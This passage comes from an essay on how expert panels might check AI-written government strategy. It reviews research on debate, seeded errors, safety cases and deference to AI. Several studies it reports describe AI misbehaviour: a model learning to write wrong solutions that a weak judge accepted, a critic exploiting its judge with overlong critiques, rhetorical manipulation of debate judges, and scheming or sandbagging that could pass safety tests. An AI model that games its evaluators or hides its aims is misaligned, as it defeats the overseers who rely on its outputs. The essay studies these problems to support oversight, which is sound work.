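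Anonymity doesn't help if everybody has read the same misleading document. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated one research paper with the help of the same AI-written critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers at a leading AI conference had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With a single paper, the narrower range could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if the critique anchored all four raters. A Delphi coordinator should therefore collect a first round of answers before giving anyone an AI's assessment.

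Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge disputed claims about science and technology after reading two AI systems argue over them. Some then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63 per cent of the time when answering privately before the discussion, and 62 per cent of the time after it.

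The researchers also combined people's private answers into group votes. When they weighted each vote by the voter's stated confidence, the groups were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent before they read the arguments. This was the most accurate method in the study, but its small lead over discussion could be due to chance, and the researchers calculated the votes from answers they already had. The discussions in the study were also ten-minute talks between strangers, which are a poor substitute for three weeks of work by experts who can show one another evidence.

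Carro and colleagues ran similar tests on panels of AI models, where they could control who believed what. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority members abandoned a right answer during discussion 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, minority members abandoned right answers 11 per cent of the time and wrong ones 28 per cent, and discussion made these panels more accurate. When panels of three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Human panels may behave differently, but these results fit the older experiments on conformity. They give a government some reason to appoint people who think differently and to let them disagree in the final report.

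Private rounds take longer than a meeting and lose some of the benefits of conversation, such as clearing up a misunderstanding with a quick question. A reasonable compromise is to record private verdicts both before and after a discussion. The cabinet should receive both sets, because opinions can converge without becoming more accurate.

### Making reviewers answer for their checking

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to explain themselves. In *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996), Mosier and colleagues had students and commercial pilots carry out simulated flights with automated aids. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so this correlation doesn't show that a minister can make reviewers check more by announcing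 that they are accountable.

Financial incentives may not help either. Recchia and colleagues told half of their participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their questioning became more accurate. The offer had no significant effect on how often participants were right or how far they moved towards the model's answer. The reward was small and rather indirect, so a larger one might work better.

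It seems better to hold reviewers accountable for their checking than for how the strategy turns out. A panel member who expects blame when a strategy goes wrong may find it safest to agree with the AI, since nobody is likely to criticise her for following a system that usually does well. Or she may reject everything, because people rarely find out that a rejected plan would have worked. To make her accountable for her checking, the panel could have her write next to each main claim whether she worked it out herself, looked up its sources or took it on trust, and sign her name. This takes little effort, and it would show the cabinet if no one had checked the forecast.

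### Arguments for both sides

A plan that recommends a halt contains the case for halting, and a reviewer who reads only the plan may not think of the case against halting. An obvious remedy is to ask the system for the strongest argument on each side.

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, such arguments helped people when the model was wrong but brought no reliable overall benefit. The evidence that they helped with wrong answers came from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance. On average, people who read the arguments raised the odds they gave the model's answer by a factor of about 2.9, compared with about 5 for people who didn't. Those who read the arguments ended up right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others.

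Seeing both sides seems to have made people more sceptical of the model in general. When a model is right three times out of four, general scepticism does harm three times as often as it can help. Their stated probabilities were also less accurate by a standard measure, the Brier score (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). A government might accept that trade-off if it fears one disastrous plan much more than the loss of a good one.

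The procedure also makes weak arguments look stronger than they are. If the evidence for the halt is overwhelming, two equally long and polished essays will make the question seem more evenly balanced than it is.

### Debate between AI systems

*Debate* goes further by letting the two sides answer each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers and can point out each other's mistakes. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, then picks a winner. The judge only has to recognise a flaw once the opponent has pointed to it, rather than find it alone. The proposal depends on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

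Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a lone AI argues for one answer. In most of these experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Debate helped the judges, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

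This result suggests that panels are at risk when they hear from only one AI adviser, but it exaggerates the risk, since an honest adviser would not argue for the wrong answer half the time. The benefit of debate also depended on the debaters having text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges on many kinds of task in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. When the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

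Later results with human judges have been better, but not by much. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about disputed COVID-19 claims judged 70 per cent of them correctly. Carro and colleagues chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while a lone consultant left it at about 50 per cent. Even after debate, the judges did only eight percentage points better than random guessing.

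Their confidence did help to predict their accuracy. When the researchers kept only the answers in which people were at least 85 per cent confident, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, but nearly three-quarters of the answers were discarded. A panel could use the same method to decide which verdicts to pass on to the cabinet, if it is willing to say "we don't know" on most questions.

Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story with a known culprit. In some debates, one side used extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies or an early fact meant to fix the judge's opinion. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study was too small to show whether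 any one of the four styles had an effect on its own. The researchers also used only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Still, the manipulating side kept its advantage even though both sides had the same facts and could answer each other.

### One good critique

A panel may not need a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup in which one AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. One independent critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and later rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

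The other two combinations showed no gain. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's assessment instead of checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation could plausibly apply to people too. Before a panel relies on an AI critic, it could test the critic on old plans with known flaws. It could also require the economist to check each serious objection herself. For example, if the objection is that companies can lease computing power abroad, she would look for an actual lease.

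AI critics can find things that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. In some cases, they remarked that an AI had raised a good point, even a major one, that every human reviewer had overlooked. One scientist thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, while the human reviews made points that come only from years of experience. These are individual comments and don't measure how often either kind of reviewer was right.

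Developers can also use a critic while they train a system, which might make it less likely to produce unsound plans that win approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 per cent with one, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

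In early trials the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Its critiques grew very long and it won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. A panel could set a similar limit on objections to the halt plan, but some objections, possibly including the one about relocation, need more than 150 words.

Reassuring claims probably need the most attention. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI models code to check for security holes, along with notes from an analysis tool. False notes saying a safeguard existed raised the share of real holes the models missed by up to 19 percentage points. False notes saying a safeguard was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the safeguard and found it. Telling a model to treat assurances as claims to verify didn't reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step raised one model's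 accuracy by 12 points when the notes were false, but another model gained less, and that gain could have been due to chance.

These auditors were machines, but a person who reads "companies cannot rent enough computing power abroad" also has nothing prompting them to check it. The chair could give one member a list of every reassuring claim in the plan and ask her to check only those, instead of urging everyone to be careful.

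### Why strategy is harder to debate

Nearly all of these experiments asked judges to choose between two answers or say whether a solution was correct, and the researchers knew the right answer. A government deciding whether to halt frontier training has many options. Two debaters arguing for and against a six-month halt might never mention a licensing scheme, and the judge could pick the better of two bad plans. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may also share its mistaken belief about relocation, so neither will challenge it.

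Debate can't settle the value judgement either. Debaters could help by showing that giving medical research a certain weight has strange consequences, but the judge would still have to choose the weight.

A panel can bring debate closer to the conditions of the experiments by splitting off narrower questions from the plan. "Could a company move a training run abroad within six months?" has two possible answers, and much of the evidence is facts that a debater can quote and a reviewer can look up. Debate seems worth trying on such questions. The panel would learn less from a debate on the whole plan, and nobody could score enough past debates on halts to find out whether the better side usually wins.

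### An opposing team and DeepMind's safety case

Officials can assign some experts to argue that the strategy is wrong and to look for options it leaves out. This procedure addresses confirmation bias and the reluctance of polite people to object. The closest documented example involving a long argument about AI is an outside review of a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

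Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, because that would take both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that the model lacked them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out to show that this argument failed.

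Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts. Two members then each examined the logic of one branch of the argument and criticised the other's findings. Others looked for ways the model could cause harm, checked whether cited papers supported the claims, or weighed the test results. Finally, the team built *counter-cases*, organised arguments that the conclusion does not follow.

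In one counter-case, the reviewers criticized DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness. Nine of them checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three separate tests in all. They added that a model might do badly on purpose, and that DeepMind hadn't ruled this out.

In another counter-case, the reviewers attacked the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because ordinary supervision stops ordinary people from doing so. The reviewers replied with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. In the last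 counter-case, the reviewers argued that testing a model isn't enough without evidence about how the company controls updates, protects its tests and resists commercial pressure.

These are good objections, though some are stronger than others. The reviewers defined severe harm as more than a billion dollars in losses, at least a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was well below the financial threshold. Both examples were also accidents, while DeepMind's text is mainly about a model that causes harm deliberately and in secret. The CrowdStrike example does damage the case's headline claim, which went beyond the text in holding that the model could not cause severe harm even if its aims were bad.

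The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it as research. They also didn't know whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They tried to judge how strongly each test result supported the conclusion, but gave no numbers because the necessary probabilities were too subjective and the evidence overlapped. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked the specific behaviours tested, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities. They meant their counter-cases to show only that DeepMind hadn't yet justified its conclusion, and did not conclude that Gemini was dangerous.

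A panel on the halt could copy several parts of this review. The team's combined notes from the first solitary reading already contained many of the main objections, and members with more relevant experience found more of them. The whole review took about four person-months, slightly less than seven experts working full time for three weeks. An opposing team of this kind would therefore use up most of the halt panel's capacity, unless the government appointed a second group. The reviewers also said closer contact with DeepMind could have saved effort, since they could have sent the case back early to ask for the missing information.

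The review doesn't show how good its reviewers were at finding flaws, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in the safety case. People whose job is to object will also find something wrong with almost any long document. To know how much weight to give their objections, a government would have to see what they say about sound plans and how often they miss serious flaws in bad ones.

### Why agreement rates mislead

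A busy official may instead look at how often the panel agrees with the AI, which is easy to measure but reveals very little about how well the panel catches errors. Suppose 95 per cent of the AI's plans are good, and a careful panel rejects 70 per cent of the bad plans and none of the good ones. Out of every 100 plans, the panel approves the 95 good ones and 1.5 of the 5 bad ones, so it agrees with the AI 96.5 per cent of the time. A panel that always defers agrees 100 per cent of the time and approves all 5 bad plans.

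A panel with no skill at all can match the careful panel's figure by rejecting 3.5 per cent of plans at random.

| Panel | Agrees with the machine | Bad plans approved, per 100 plans | Share of planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of errors, rejects nothing sound | 96.5% | 1.5 | 70% |
| Rejects 3.5% of plans at random | 96.5% | 4.8 | 3.5% |
| Always defers | 100% | 5 | 0% |

With few plans, even the difference between approval rates of 96.5 and 100 per cent often disappears. In about 55 per cent of years, a careful panel that reviews 17 plans a year will approve them all, just as a panel that reads nothing would, because the plans have no flaws or the panel misses them.

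### Seeded errors

Seeded errors are known flaws planted in material under review, and the last column of the table shows how they can be used to tell the panels apart. Airports similarly use software to add images of weapons to scans of ordinary bags. Seeded errors test whether people notice that part of a plan is wrong, whereas comprehension audits test whether they understand it.

A few seeded errors are enough to expose complete deference. If a careful panel catches 70 per cent of seeded errors, the chance that it misses five in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. Measuring a panel's skill takes many more, because a panel that catches 14 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent.

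Seeded errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose the panel catches 14 of 20 seeded errors and also finds 7 real ones. If real errors are as likely to be caught as seeded ones, those 7 are about 70 per cent of the total, so the plans contained about 10 and about 3 remain. But if real errors are only half as likely to be caught, the 7 are about 35 per cent, and about 13 remain. The estimate depends on how realistic the seeded errors are, which can't be judged from the reviewers' results.

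Realistic seeded flaws are difficult to make. A wrong total is easy to insert, but reviewers catch it easily. To make a more useful flaw, the writer would base the relocation estimate on a year when no data centre abroad had chips to spare, then adjust every later figure to match. The writer has to be nearly as expert as the reviewers, and other experts have to agree that the result is a serious flaw and not a defensible choice.

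*Tampered ML* (2026) describes a way to check planted flaws in the design of machine-learning experiments. Researchers insert a realistic flaw into a design from a published paper. A human reviewer sees the original and the altered version side by side, without knowing which is which, and chooses the sounder one. The reviewer then learns what the flaw was and judges whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. Officials could screen flaws to plant in a strategy the same way. But a reviewer with both versions only has to compare them, so success at this task doesn't show that a panel would find the flaw in a single 30-page plan.

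The errors that matter most may also be unfamiliar kinds that AI systems make and people wouldn't think to insert. An AI could write some of these, but the system that wrote the plan can't insert a kind of mistake it doesn't recognise as one. A government could collect real errors that earlier panels missed and someone found later, then insert them into new plans. These would be the most realistic test errors available, but for strategy there would be very few at first.

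If reviewers know that every plan contains exactly one planted flaw, they may stop looking once they have found it, so the number should vary and sometimes be zero. Some planted passages should look odd but be correct, to measure how often the panel rejects sound work. Someone outside the panel has to keep a list of the planted passages and remove them all before the plan reaches the cabinet. Hiding one or two flaws in real plans takes up less of the panel's time than writing a whole false plan, which would take three weeks to review when the panel can read only 17 plans a year.

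Officials can seed a plan with wrong facts, bad forecasts, gaps in an argument and inconsistencies, such as counting a month's delay to medical research as a serious loss in one chapter and a trivial one in another. They can't seed a wrong answer to whether the halt is worth that delay, because that question has no agreed right answer.

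## What authority the panel's verdict should have

A government can treat the panel's verdict as advice, a veto, a required approval, or ratification of something it has already done. If the cabinet is free to ignore the verdict, a panel could catch 70 per cent of planted errors and still change nothing. But seven unelected panellists with the power to stop a policy could use it simply because they dislike the policy's aims.

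### Advice, veto, approval and ratification

When the verdict is *advice*, the official makes the decision and answers for any mistake. If the system recommends the six-month halt and the panel opposes it, the minister chooses between them, and the experts can only publish their objections or resign. The US Food and Drug Administration faced a similar choice over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of the eleven voting members of an advisory committee rejected the main evidence that the drug works. The agency approved it anyway seven months later, and three members resigned. The vote was public, so people could see that the agency had overruled its experts, and Congress investigated.

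A *veto* lets the panel stop a plan but not start one. It protects people from rash action, but if the system recommends against a halt that the panel thinks the danger calls for, the panel has nothing to veto. This gap is serious when the system's developer would lose money from a halt. The minister answers for plans that go ahead, and the panel should answer for sound plans that it blocks, although those mistakes rarely come to light.

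With *required approval*, a plan cannot go ahead until the panel approves it. Committees that oversee experiments on human subjects usually have this power. Unlike a veto, it blocks a plan when the panel gives no verdict, which will happen often if the panel is overworked. Suppose ministries want to act on 100 AI-written plans in a year, 20 of them flawed. The panel has time to read 17, chosen at random. It rejects 70 per cent of the flawed plans it reads and 10 per cent of the sound ones.

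| Panel's power | Sound plans that go ahead (of 80) | Flawed plans that go ahead (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| Veto | 79 | 18 |
| Required approval | 12 | 1 |

The veto hardly changes anything, while required approval stops almost every plan, including 68 sound ones. Ministers would soon press the panel to approve plans faster. It also becomes harder to tell who is responsible, since the minister can say that the experts approved the plan and the experts can say that they only checked the evidence.

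Under *ratification*, the government acts first and the panel judges later, so the AI's strategy initially takes effect even if the panel disagrees with it. The British government imposed England's first coronavirus lockdown in March 2020 under a law that let urgent rules take effect at once and lapse unless Parliament approved them. The House of Commons approved them on 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect. By then, members could end the lockdown but couldn't undo it. A panel that reports a month into a halt would be in the same position. The minister answers for that first month, and the panel shares the blame for whatever follows its approval. Ratification does avoid much of the harm caused by delay.

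A government could also give the panel different powers over different claims. The panel could block the halt if a factual claim is false or the causal claim lacks support, because it can show its evidence to anyone who objects. It would only advise on the value judgement, and a minister who overruled it would have to publish her reasons. But deciding whether a claim lacks support also requires a value judgement. Whether a 60 per cent chance that companies will stay is good enough depends on how bad it would be if they left. The cabinet should therefore set that threshold before the panel starts work. Otherwise, experts who dislike the halt could block it by demanding more evidence than anyone could collect.

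### Responsibility without control

All four arrangements assume that the panel can judge the plan. If it can't, the panel's main effect may be to change who gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over a failure takes the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

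One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practised for. They made serious mistakes. But in much of the public discussion, people treated the crash as a simple case of pilot error and didn't ask why pilots who normally supervised the autopilot were so poorly prepared to take over from it.

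Panel members could end up in a similar position. The South African experts had no control over the final redraft, but if it turns out to contain a serious mistake, many people will still remember it as the policy an expert panel reviewed.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that they depend on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The experiments on deference, including his own with Chen on risk scores for defendants, give good reason to doubt it. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that couldn't defend an algorithm on its merits can add a human reviewer and defend the combination. This gives the public a false sense of security and makes it easier for the agency and the vendor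 to avoid responsibility.

Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that a company has less reason to ask whether it should use an AI system at all if it can satisfy the law by setting up a review department, and that the burden falls on reviewers with little power. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* discusses British data protection law, which had a rule against decisions made solely by machines. It argues that if an official merely rubber-stamps the computer's score, the decision is fully automated in practice, so the rule should forbid it.

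That test would be useful for panels. If a panel endorses a halt without checking the forecast or the relocation claim, the government should describe the result as an AI recommendation that some experts have partly checked, even though ministers will prefer to call it "independently reviewed".

### What a weak check can still do

Defenders of review can reply that even a weak check leaves a record and deters misconduct. Say a developer could gain £10 million by having its system exaggerate one figure, but would lose £200 million in contracts if anyone found out. If the panel catches only one such exaggeration in ten, the expected loss is £20 million, twice the gain.

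But the threat of exposure deters only people who know they are doing something wrong. It won't prevent an honest mistake about relocation, or a habit of exaggeration that the developer hasn't noticed.

The panel's record is useful even when its verdict is wrong, and without a panel there might be no record. If companies leave the country during the halt, an inquiry can read the record and learn that four members took the relocation claim on trust, that the economist objected, and that the minister saw her objection. The next panel could then spend its time on relocation.

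These benefits may be smaller than the harm if officials relax because a panel exists. Imagine that officials working alone catch 40 per cent of flawed plans, and that a weak panel catches 20 per cent. If both check independently and the officials work as hard as before, together they catch:

1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52 per cent

If the officials leave more of the checking to the panel and their own rate falls to 20 per cent, the combined rate is:

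1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent

The government now catches fewer flawed plans than it did without a panel. In this example, the panel does harm if having it lowers the officials' own detection rate below 25 per cent. Nobody has measured how much officials relax their own checks when there is a panel, so the reply to Green is plausible but unproven.

Green wants to replace human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. For an AI strategy adviser, the evidence could include the panel's results on seeded errors. Because the public would approve the procedure and not each plan, the review could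 happen long before an urgent question arises. Much of the evidence would be about errors of fact and arithmetic, though, because those are the easiest to seed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions, as an AI strategy adviser does.

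Awareness alone is a weak protection, since even doctors trained in AI did worse when a chatbot's suggestions contained errors. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the closest the article comes to requiring a panel, and it concerns a question with a right answer.

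None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

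Article 14 almost certainly doesn't cover strategic advice to a government. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The last area covers systems that help judges or are meant to influence elections, but not systems that advise a cabinet on policy. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, and a government might well classify a halt on frontier training as a national security matter. The European Commission can add new uses within the eight areas, and it could try to argue that advising a cabinet is part of a democratic process, though that would stretch the Act's wording.

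Extending Article 14 to cabinet advice would also leave Green's main question open. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch, so a panel could comply fully and still miss most flawed plans.

### Partial and full deference

Some researchers expect review to become impractical whatever the law requires. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argued in a February 2026 Redwood Research essay that refusing to defer to AIs will become steadily less competitive as the systems improve. They imagine thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI working together at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, each copy would do nearly three years' worth of human work during a three-week panel review.

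Under *full deference*, people trust the systems with everything, including safety research and strategy, and have no way to stop them if they turn out hostile. Under *partial deference*, people keep some tasks for themselves or some means of control. For example, a government might let the systems estimate how quickly inspectors could build their tests, while people judged whether the halt was worthwhile. Even under full deference, Greenblatt and Stastny want people to decide long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. The systems would have to obey a chosen group of people, be honest with them, and let them modify the systems or shut them down.

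According to a footnote in the essay, leaving the highest strategic decisions to people advised by the AI probably wouldn't lower the standard the AI has to meet by much. That seems right. If a cabinet chooses among three plans after the AI has researched them all and described their risks, it depends on the AI almost as much as a cabinet that lets the AI choose.

Greenblatt and Stastny say that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that it would be much better to buy more time. Their best guess is that a developer should defer fully if it has no time left and can't get any more. They tentatively put the chance of success above 90 per cent, even with only about a month's lead over rivals, provided that the first systems are good enough. They offer this estimate as an opinion and don't derive it, and most of the difficulty is in making the first systems good enough.

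To find out whether the first systems are good enough, they propose several tests:

- Ask a system to reproduce research that an organisation finished but never published, so that the answers can't be in its training data.
- Deliberately weaken human supervision during training, measure how much worse the system behaves, and use the trend to predict what will happen on tasks that people can't supervise.
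- Give a system an easy chance to cheat and see whether it takes it.
- Run a long trial project before handing over the real work.

If the systems will have five months after the handover, a one-month trial at 50 times human speed would contain about four years of work from each copy. People would then have to check that work. Greenblatt and Stastny think this is the main difficulty, because some conceptual projects take nearly as long to check as to carry out.

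The tests also can't show that a system is honest. The two researchers assume that developers have separately ruled out scheming, since a scheming system could pass by behaving well until the handover. Some decisions, such as building a more capable successor, are too dangerous to try in a test. Strategic judgement is also harder to test against past examples than research ability is. The researchers expect the tests to help developers improve their systems, but not to provide high assurance.

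People may not accept an AI's advice even after deciding to defer to it. An AI might tell its own developer to slow down, and the managers could ignore it or train the next version not to give that advice. A developer that defers only when it likes the answer gives the AI little authority, just as a minister gives an advisory panel little authority if she can overrule it in private.

### A parliament of AI advisers

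Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, makes a more specific proposal in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*. People would grade AI agents on how they reach their conclusions, including how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. To keep graders from rewarding answers they already agree with, developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. He suggests asking how student loan policies affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal.

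Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions to form a "parliament of advisors". Given an important question, such as whether to release a new model, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate it and return a combined answer. Clymer thinks a developer should defer to that answer if the process gives better answers than people would otherwise reach, even if they are imperfect. By that standard, a human panel that disagreed with the parliament would have no veto, though it could still supply facts that the agents lacked.

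He would test the agents using a cut-off date, as Carlsmith also suggests, and hold back everything from after 2020. Developers would then check whether the agents forecast later events better than people do, and whether they can discover the key results researchers have found since.

The forecasting part looks achievable. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was highly competitive with the consensus of active prediction markets, in a modest number of forecasts made before the events. There is also some evidence that a parliament needs diverse members. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested AI models on 202 forecasting questions. When different models with the same information deliberated, their average error, measured by log loss, fell by 0.020, or about 4 per cent. This means that the typical probability they gave to what actually happened rose by a factor of:

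e^0.020 ≈ 1.02

That is a rise from about 60 to 61 per cent. Three copies of one model gained nothing from the same process. Clymer's agents would differ only in some details of their training, so they might be more like the copies.

Keeping the answers out of the training data is difficult. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* explains that training data from the web also includes later commentary about whether a company's past statements proved accurate. Similarly, an agent could seem to predict the events of 2021 because one misdated article about them got through the filter.

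Forecasts about the distant future are harder to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a question about events up to 2040, to which two AI forecasters gave probabilities of 7 and 8.8 per cent. A human forecaster with an excellent record said 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody will know for years. A test on the years since 2020 can't include questions like this one, because their outcomes aren't known yet.

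Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the agents are badly misaligned. An agent that only wanted approval would appear to seek the truth as long as people could check its work, so developers would need separate evidence that its aims were sound. He hopes that agents who start out roughly honest will notice and correct one another's faults. A commenter objected that a group of agents with slightly wrong goals is more likely to drift unpredictably than to correct itself. Clymer answered that human institutions are full of people with mixed motives and still tend to improve over time. This comparison may be too optimistic, because people have thousands of years of experience with how other people go wrong and very little with how AI agents do.

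Clymer also accepts that some agents may reason like Republicans and others like Democrats, depending on who graded them. This matters more when the parliament advises a government. The developer would decide how many agents of each kind to include and how much weight each one gets, a decision that voters make in an ordinary parliament.

### The gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system tries to seize power. Governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need them to work, pay taxes, fight and run the administration, and because officials can refuse orders. If AI does most of this work, governments will have less reason to care what citizens want.

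The paper compares this with states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. The comparison has limits, since Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, which is a reason to build strong institutions before governments come to depend on AI.

In a milder version of this future, politicians still formally make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards still exist, but they struggle to control the systems that carry out policy and may need more AI to review what those systems do.

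Panel review is poorly suited to preventing a gradual transfer of decisions from people to AI, because a panel judges one plan at a time. The halt plan might propose AI inspectors because they are cheaper and more accurate than human ones. The panel could confirm this and reasonably approve the plan. But a human inspector can refuse an illegal order or talk to a newspaper, and a later government that wanted to close a critic's company might find the AI inspectors more obedient. If each of 50 approved plans moves 2 per cent of the remaining human decisions to AI, people will end up making about 36 per cent of the decisions they made at the start (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), a change no panel would have approved in one step.

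Greenblatt and Stastny also want people to stay in charge in the long run, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether obedient AI is enough. Kulveit and colleagues say it isn't, because firms and governments that keep people involved may lose to competitors that don't. An AI that obeys its government could help that government stop needing its citizens. Greenblatt and Stastny hope obedient AI would use its abilities to buy time and preserve human influence. Neither side has much evidence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism without measuring how fast it would work, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

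### Decisions that people cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that people might reasonably object to being governed by an AI's advice, even if the advice were excellent. He thinks the legitimacy of a public decision depends partly on whether people can take part in making it and understand how it came about, so algorithms that nobody can follow threaten legitimacy even when they produce good results. He models this on David Estlund's argument that knowing more than others about what a country should do does not give someone the right to rule it.

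Danaher considers two responses, resisting such systems by keeping them out of public decisions and accommodating them by finding ways for people to keep taking part. He doubts that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value about public decision-making.

A decision can be legitimate even if most citizens can't follow the reasoning behind it, as long as some people can follow it and challenge it on their behalf. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but most don't consider the rates illegitimate. The bank's officials can explain the decision to a parliament, and outside economists understand it well enough to disagree in public.

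A panel could explain an AI's strategy to the people it affects, giving reasons they can dispute. This may be a better justification for having a panel than how often it catches errors. If the government orders the halt, the companies will ask why they have to stop work for six months. The economist can explain why she expects them to stay in the country, and their own economists can dispute her evidence. The minister can explain why she considers reducing danger more important than speeding up medical research, and voters can remove her if they disagree. But if the only reason anyone can give for the 30 per cent forecast is that the system produced it, the companies have no reasoning to dispute, and the panel's approval doesn't provide any.
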